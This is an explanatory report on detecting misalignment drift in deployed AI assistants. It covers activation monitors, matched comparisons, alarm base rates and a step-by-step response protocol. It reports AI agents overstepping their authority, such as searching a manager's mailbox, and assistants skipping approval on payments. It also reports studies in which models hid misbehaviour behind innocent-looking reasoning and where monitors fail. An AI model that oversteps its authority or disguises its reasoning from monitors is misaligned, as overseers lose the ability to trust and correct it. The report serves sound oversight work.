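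In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) made the matched comparison while training four open-weight models. Before training, they extracted each model's directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a separate predictor for each language model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes.

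The researchers counted a saved version of a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On training data the monitor had not seen, it missed 1.8% of 217 dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% and flagged 25.5%. Even the better monitor gave little early warning. Its alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four of 24 dangerous training runs, at the same check in 16 and afterwards in four.

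Harmless training also moves the readings, so a shift does not show that a change is harmful, even when the prompts are matched. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training. But misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% in all four models after safe training, compared with 7.4–26.4% after dangerous training. The pattern of movement across the seven traits distinguished the two kinds of training much better than the total distance moved.

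Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found the same problem with Qwen3.5-9B. Training the model on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful advice then did, although the correct advice didn't make its behaviour worse. Readings from two training runs on the same data could also differ by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training. If the company trains its assistant on new records, it should train another copy on the same number of vetted records and compare the two. Repeating the training shows how much the readings vary by chance.

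Some harmful changes may not appear in the chosen direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also failed when training started from a model that was already misaligned, so internal readings can also fail when the reference was never acceptable.

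### When readings and behaviour disagree

Kaplan compared internal readings with behaviour in versions of Qwen trained on 6,000 medical answers. The share of harmful answers varied between versions. The behavioural test measured whether the model declined options that would expand its own resources or access beyond what a task required. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. It gives the change in the internal reading as a fraction of the change caused by training only on harmful answers, and the change in behaviour in percentage points.

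| Harmful share of training | Power-seeking reading | Declined, reasoning off | Declined, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected, although the measurement of its internal activity had already moved most of the way. Turning off the reasoning revealed the change in behaviour. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, were enough to hide roughly four-fifths of the change. These results come from one small reasoning model, and Kaplan leaves open whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger ones.

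A company might shorten its assistant's reasoning to save money and then find that the assistant requests approval less often. The shorter reasoning explains why the drop happened when it did, but an earlier change in training may be the underlying cause. The company can find out by also running the version from before that training change with the shorter reasoning. A company without access to activations can learn much of what they would show by running both versions with reasoning on and off.

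The same material can have very different effects as context and as training data. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original Qwen's conversation, as if the model had written them. With reasoning on, its rate of declining stayed within a point of the rate after correct examples, and none of its answers to 194 medical questions were harmful. It ran out of tokens while still reasoning about another 46. Training only on harmful answers lowered the rate of declining by 12 points. The reset test described earlier can help show whether context or training caused a shift.

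### What a stated reason points to

An assistant's written reasoning may explain why it skipped approval. If the assistant cites a new external constraint, such as a rule or a broken tool, the company can check it. If the reason reflects a new priority, the assistant is giving different weight to facts that haven't changed.

| Stated reason | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "The refund limit is now $500" | New constraint | Look up the limit, then rerun the job with the old one |
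| "The approval tool is down" | New constraint | Read the tool's log, then rerun the job with a working tool |
| "The manager's note counts as approval" | Changed belief | State the rule in the request |
| "Waiting for approval would delay the payment" | New priority, if delays are no longer than before | Offer the same trade-off in unrelated work |
| "Nobody reviews this account" | Unwanted goal, new or old | Give the old version the same job |

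If the assistant cites the new refund limit as its reason for skipping approval but still skips approval after the company restores the old limit, the new limit was probably not the reason. Testing a stated reason therefore requires changing the circumstance the assistant cited and checking whether its action changes too.

Stated reasons also depend on the mix of work. Suppose the assistant has always mentioned delay in 30% of urgent jobs and 5% of others. If urgent jobs rise from 10% to 50% of the work, the share of all jobs in which it mentions delay rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. The assistant reasons about each kind of job as before, though the increase looks like a new concern with speed. The company should compare the reasons the two versions give on the same jobs.

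### How well written reasoning reflects the cause

Kaplan also had a classifier judge the reasoning behind Qwen's answers. In the version trained only on harmful advice, 52 of 335 answers were misaligned, and 22 of those followed reasoning the classifier judged aligned. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about two in five of the misaligned answers. The classifier had passed checks on answers but not on reasoning, so this figure is rough.

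Another experiment suggests that the content of the reasoning is only part of what affects the answer. Kaplan replaced Qwen's reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence. In the version trained on 75% harmful advice, the rate of declining fell by 23 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of the filler is uncertain, but if it is real, some of the improvement came from having any text before the answer, which reading the model's arguments would not reveal.

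Kaplan reviews earlier studies which found that a model's reasoning can reveal more or less than its answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. In 40–80% of its misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was acceptable, so a monitor that checked only answers would have missed the problem. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on harmful medical advice and found that its reasoning often gave a harmless-sounding justification for a bad answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to make its reasoning look innocent.

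An alarming stated reason is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but an innocent one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and it is weaker still if the developer trained the model to produce acceptable reasoning. If a new model stops mentioning a motive that the old one mentioned, the company should not assume the motive is gone, because the new model may write down less of what affects its actions.

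Recent models make this more likely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

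### Translating activations into text

According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

One of the team's approaches is to convert activations into readable sentences, a method described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the sentences showed that the model planned to end with "rabbit" before it wrote the line. For the company's assistant, such a tool might produce the text "expects no audit" before an unapproved payment, even if the written reasoning mentioned only a deadline.

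Anthropic has already used this method in its safety work, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. To identify drift, the company also needs to compare the tool's output for the old and current versions on matched requests. The output "expects no audit" may correctly describe a payment that leaves no audit trail, and the old version might have yielded the same output. If both versions yield it but only the current one skips approval, the expectation alone doesn't explain the change. If only the current version yields it, the company can state in the request that auditors will review the payment and see whether the assistant asks for approval again.

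## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

Every method described so far makes mistakes, and the company needs to know how often before it relies on one. It can find out by testing its monitor on periods when it already knows what changed. It also needs a plan for responding to alarms, because even a good monitor will raise some when the assistant's objective has not changed.

### Building test periods

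The company can build most test periods from its own log. Drawing tasks at random from the reference period gives a period with no change. Drawing a larger share of sensitive tasks, or only tasks from one department, simulates a harmless change in work or users. To simulate a new tool version, the company has to rerun the old assistant with that version. To plant a change in policy, it can rerun the assistant with an added instruction to ask for approval less often. The planted change should be small in some periods and large in others, and some periods should also contain a harmless change.

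The table gives the expected results for two simple detectors. One tracks how often the assistant asks for approval across all tasks, and the other tracks how often it asks on sensitive tasks. Both compare 1,000 current tasks with the reference period from cases A and B and raise an alarm when the difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. In the new mix, half the tasks are sensitive, up from a fifth.

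| Test period | Alarms from the overall rate | Alarms from sensitive tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 5% |
| New mix, same policy | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Same mix, asking on sensitive tasks falls from 60% to 50% | 21% | 52% |
| Same mix, asking falls from 60% to 35% | 84% | Over 99% |
| New mix, asking falls from 60% to 50% | Nearly 100% | 68% |
| New mix, asking falls from 60% to 35% | 28% | Over 99% |

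If the company tested for false alarms only when nothing had changed, the two detectors would look equally good. So it should report false alarms under harmless change separately, and give the detection rate for each size of drift.

The overall detector's near-perfect score in the fifth row doesn't show that it can detect drift, because the new mix of tasks would have set it off anyway. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) guards against this error by pairing each shifted stream of data with an unchanged one. A detection counts only if the alarm comes after the shift and the unchanged stream causes no alarm. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, but only 694 counted as detections. The company should pair the period containing the planted drift with one that has the same new mix of tasks but no planted drift.

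Some evaluations measure false alarms only on data that hasn't changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on income data for 30 simulated days without drift. One popular measure, the population stability index, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. The maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but it also almost never detected the change when Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years. A low false alarm rate can therefore simply mean that a detector misses real changes too.

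A harmless change of tools can make a detector raise far more false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors of agents hijacked by hidden instructions. They masked the tool names in the test records, so that familiar tools looked new, and changed nothing else. One detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7%.

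Planted changes can also contain artifacts that make them easy to detect. In the synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training records but only 5% of the attacked ones. A simple text classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.999. But it had learned to recognize how the data was generated, and on another benchmark it scored 0.520, barely better than guessing. The company should remove its added instruction from whatever the monitor reads, and plant changes in several different ways.

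*TRACE*, a benchmark of household tasks, had a similar leak because one field recorded the planted change from the moment it began. Its designers removed that field before the main test. The benchmark is useful here because it plants changes in an agent's surroundings, such as a moved object or a new rule, as well as in its decisions. Detectors have to identify which part of the system changed. With the field removed, they scored about 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications.

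### Two checks for tests that adjust for context

Cobb and Van Looveren argue that alarm rates at fixed thresholds are noisy and depend on the choice of thresholds. Their two checks, which appeared earlier in their comparison of detectors, avoid relying on a single alarm threshold.

The first check uses only harmless periods. If the test is sound, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The size of any departure is

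K = max over x of |F(x) − x|

where F(x) is the share of harmless periods with a p-value of x or less. As before, with 100 periods a K of up to about 0.15 is consistent with a perfect test. The overall detector in the table would have a K close to 1 under the new mix, because nearly all its p-values would be close to zero.

This check is weak at strict thresholds. If the company sets a test to raise false alarms 1% of the time but it raises them 5% of the time, the gap is only 0.04, which K would easily miss. The company should also count false alarms at the threshold it uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it needs about 150 harmless periods with no alarms. Few companies can set aside that many real weeks, so most of these periods will be resampled from the same log and less varied than real ones.

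The second check is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen period with drift gets a lower p-value than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmless periods should contain the same changes in work as the periods with drift. Otherwise, the detector can score well just by recognising new work. The company should calculate the area separately for each size of drift, because a single figure would depend on how many large and small drifts it planted.

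A test needs to pass both checks. A test that returned random p-values would pass the first but fail the second, with an area of 0.5. A test with a large area but uneven p-values is easier to fix, because changing the threshold may be enough.

### Three recent detectors by this standard

| Detector | What it watches | Drift in the test | Harmless change in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
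| *Nautilus Compass* | Users' prompts | 50 invented prompts | None | Area of 0.92 |
| Fan and colleagues | Written procedures that agents reuse | 174 generated changes and 107 real ones | 550 edits that broke nothing | No false alarms; caught 76% of known changes |
| *Recursive Governance* | Agents' written reasoning | 7 simulated agents | None | Flagged all 7, and none of 10 unchanged agents |

The labels in the *Nautilus Compass* test describe what the user asked for, so the test involved no change in an agent. The detector's designers wrote the test prompts, then gave the detector ten examples modelled on the prompts it had misjudged. This raised the area under the curve from 0.84 to 0.92 on the same prompts, but according to the paper, the higher figure should not be read as an estimate for new data. The abstract gives 0.83 for prompts from real coding sessions, but the section on that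 test defers the results to a later publication. In live use, harmless automatic notifications from the coding software set off so many alerts that filtering them out cut false alerts by an estimated 80%.

The skill-drift benchmark by Fan and colleagues comes closest to the standard. It includes 49 identical pairs to measure false alarms when nothing has changed. Another 300 pairs differ only in formatting, and 250 contain changed values that don't affect the procedure. People checked a fifth of the benchmark and reversed no labels. The researchers also ran their system on 49 real procedures, 22 of which were out of date. It flagged 14, 12 of them correctly, and missed the other 10 that were out of date. All this drift was in the software that the procedures depend on, so the system could help the company rule out a broken tool but can't detect a change in the assistant.

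*Recursive Governance* uses a two-stage response to alarms. A score just above the threshold sends the agent to a human reviewer. If the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or the milder flag lasts longer than a set review period, the agent goes into quarantine. This is sensible because review takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it can handle most of the false alarms.

The simulation hardly tested the two stages, though. The unchanged agents all scored below the threshold and the drifted ones scored 3.3 to 8.3 times it, so no agent landed in the range where the two stages matter. With only ten unchanged agents, a false alarm rate of up to 26% is still possible. A lasting but harmless change in an agent's work could also keep the milder flag raised until the agent was quarantined.

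The monitor compares 500 reference records with 100 recent ones. Setting its alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the reference set, 250 records each, underestimates the noise by a third. In the paper's simulation, this mistake raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 90%.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Let π be the share of periods with drift, S the share of drifts the monitor catches, and F its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

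P(drift | alarm) = πS / [πS + (1 − π)F]

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports its results in this form. Suppose 1% of periods contain drift and the monitor catches 90% of them. Over 10,000 periods, the company would see:

| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

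The false alarm rate, F, has to reflect how often the work changes. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of periods with no change and 20% of periods with a harmless change, and that 30% of the periods without drift contain a harmless change. F is then 6.7%, and 12% of alarms are real. A company that tested its monitor only on periods with no change would expect 48% of alarms to be real.

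Published tests often hide this effect because they contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. One of their detectors had an area under the curve of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That share rose to 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and fell to 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks.

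*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case. Because 87% of the test runs were failures, at least 97% of the detector's flags were correct. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of its flags would be correct.

A follow-up test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its result is ten times as likely when there is drift as when there isn't, an alarm's chance of being real rises from 31% to 82%. With the monitor that raises false alarms 20% of the time, the same follow-up only raises the chance from 4% to 31%.

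Two tests that rely on the same log often make the same mistakes. If nobody recorded a change to the payment tool, both may mistake it for a change in the assistant. After such a false alarm, the follow-up test is likely to be wrong too. If, after a first alarm, a second is only twice as likely with drift as without it, the second alarm raises the chance of drift from 31% to just 48%. Rerunning the assistant is a better follow-up than analyzing the log again because it avoids this problem.

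Repeated alarms from one episode aren't independent evidence. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags calls in which an agent leaks information. If the probe had flagged each call independently with a 5% probability, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag. Only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same episodes.

The 1% chance of drift is a guess, and it should change with circumstances. If the company has just switched to a new model and thinks the chance of drift is 10%, 83% of alarms from the better monitor would be real.

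### Working through an alarm

The company can investigate an alarm in six steps, using the methods from earlier sections. Before it starts, it should save a copy of the assistant's notes and settings, because some responses to the alarm would change or delete them.

| Step | Finding | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the logs for configuration changes | Undoing a recent change restores the old behaviour | Changed configuration | Log it if the company intended the effect; otherwise roll back that change |
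| 2. Check overlap | Too few earlier tasks resemble the current ones | Cannot tell from the log | Review a sample of these tasks, then go to step 4 |
| 3. Adjust for context | No difference remains in the same context | Benign shift, if the old behaviour was acceptable | Log it |
| 4. Clear the history | The old behaviour returns | The assistant's history caused the change | Remove the notes responsible and restrict what it can save |
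| 5. Run the old and current versions | Only the current version behaves in the new way | The policy changed with the version | Restrict permissions or roll back |
| | Both versions behave in the new way | The update is not the cause | Review whether the behaviour was ever acceptable |
| 6. Test choices across unrelated tasks | The same trade-off has shifted everywhere, with equal ability, information and costs | A changed objective is the best explanation | Stop the assistant |
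| | Several explanations fit equally well | Cannot tell | Keep permissions restricted and design a better test |

The configuration check comes first because it is easy and because an unnoticed change would distort every later step. Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves did not cause the decline in Claude Code described earlier, so testing their values first would have wasted time. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic has since promised more careful versioning of changes to its system prompts, which should make this step easier.

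To show that a configuration change explains an alarm, the company has to undo the change, at least in a replay, and see whether the old behaviour comes back. A change from the same week could be a coincidence, since a busy company changes something nearly every week. Even if the company's log shows no changes, the provider may have changed something on its side.

One step may explain only part of an alarm. Suppose the rate of asking on sensitive tasks has fallen from 60% to 35%, and restoring the old payment tool brings it back to 45%. The change of tool accounts for 10 of the 25 points, and the company should investigate the other 15 in the next step.

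If only some of the tasks lack a precedent, the company can send those straight to the steps that rerun the assistant and continue to step 3 with the others.

If step 5 shows that the policy changed with the version, the company can roll back before it knows why. It can then do step 6 on a copy of the newer version while the old one does the work.

If step 6 points to a mistaken belief instead of a changed objective, the company should correct the information and let the assistant continue working.

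### Acting before the cause is known

Some alarms call for action before the investigation is over. Let P be the probability that the assistant is doing something harmful, H the harm it would do per day if so, and C the daily cost of a restriction that would prevent that harm. The restriction is worthwhile if

P × H > C

Suppose having managers approve every payment would cost $500 a day. If an alarm has a 31% chance of being real, requiring approval is worthwhile when a real problem would cause more than $1,600 of harm a day. At a 4% chance, the harm would have to exceed $11,500 a day. If a follow-up test raised the chance to 82%, the harm would have to exceed about $610 a day.

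P should include harmful behaviour from any cause. An assistant that pays the wrong supplier because of a software fault does as much damage as one that does so because it now disregards the limits of its authority. The company needs to know the cause to choose a lasting repair, but not to decide whether to limit the damage today.

Restricting an agent's permissions is usually the best early response to an alarm, because it is easy to reverse and works against most causes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks that each contained a tempting but unauthorised shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. The most capable models overstepped their authority in 43–61% of runs, though overstepping is probably rarer in ordinary use because the tasks were designed to tempt them. Despite the paper's title, these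 rates show a standing tendency, not a change over time. In 86% of the tasks, a model succeeded without overstepping in at least one run, so agents could often still do their work without the extra access.

Stopping the assistant altogether makes sense when the possible harm is severe or irreversible and no narrower restriction would prevent it. Very large payments are rare, so detecting even a big change in how the assistant handles them could take weeks. A permanent rule that a person must approve these payments is safer than waiting for an alarm.

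Warning the assistant is not an adequate response to an alarm. *Nautilus Compass* added alerts to 20 risky prompts and compared six models' answers with and without them. The alerts raised the average safety score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change indistinguishable from chance. The models became significantly better at not inventing past agreements but, if anything, slightly worse at refusing destructive actions.

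Any restriction also changes the assistant's context. Once managers approve every payment, how often the assistant asks can't be compared directly with how often it asked before, so the company should record the date the restriction began and treat the restricted period separately.

### When to approve a new reference period

If the company has found a harmless cause for the alarms and expects it to last, it can approve a new reference period for the affected tasks, because the old one would keep causing alarms. It shouldn't do so while the verdict is still "cannot tell", and an alarm shouldn't expire because nobody has looked at it.

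*Recursive Governance* sets four conditions for a baseline. The sample must cover the agent's range of tasks, including unusual and hostile ones, and must not vary too much. It needs at least 500 records for the highest-risk agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must also read at least 10% of the reasoning and judge it acceptable.

The last condition is too weak for small samples. If reviewers read 50 of 500 records and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of such records could still be unacceptable. If they read only 5 of 50, that limit rises to 45%. The company should set a minimum number of records to read and choose more of them from tasks where a mistake would do serious harm. Reviewers should also check what the assistant did, since it can reason acceptably and still act badly.

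The agent's behaviour also has to be stable during a new reference period. In the long conversations that Şenol studied, accuracy started to fall at the first turn, so any early stretch used as the reference would already include the decline. An assistant that saves notes from its first day could have the same problem. To check this, the company can compare the two halves of the proposed period with each other and with the original reference.

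After approving a new reference period, the company should test the monitor again, because a threshold that worked on the old tasks may fail on the new ones. Abbasi and colleagues' detector raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless records from kinds of work it had seen in training. At the same threshold, the rate was 10.6% for harmless records from web browsing, which it had not seen.
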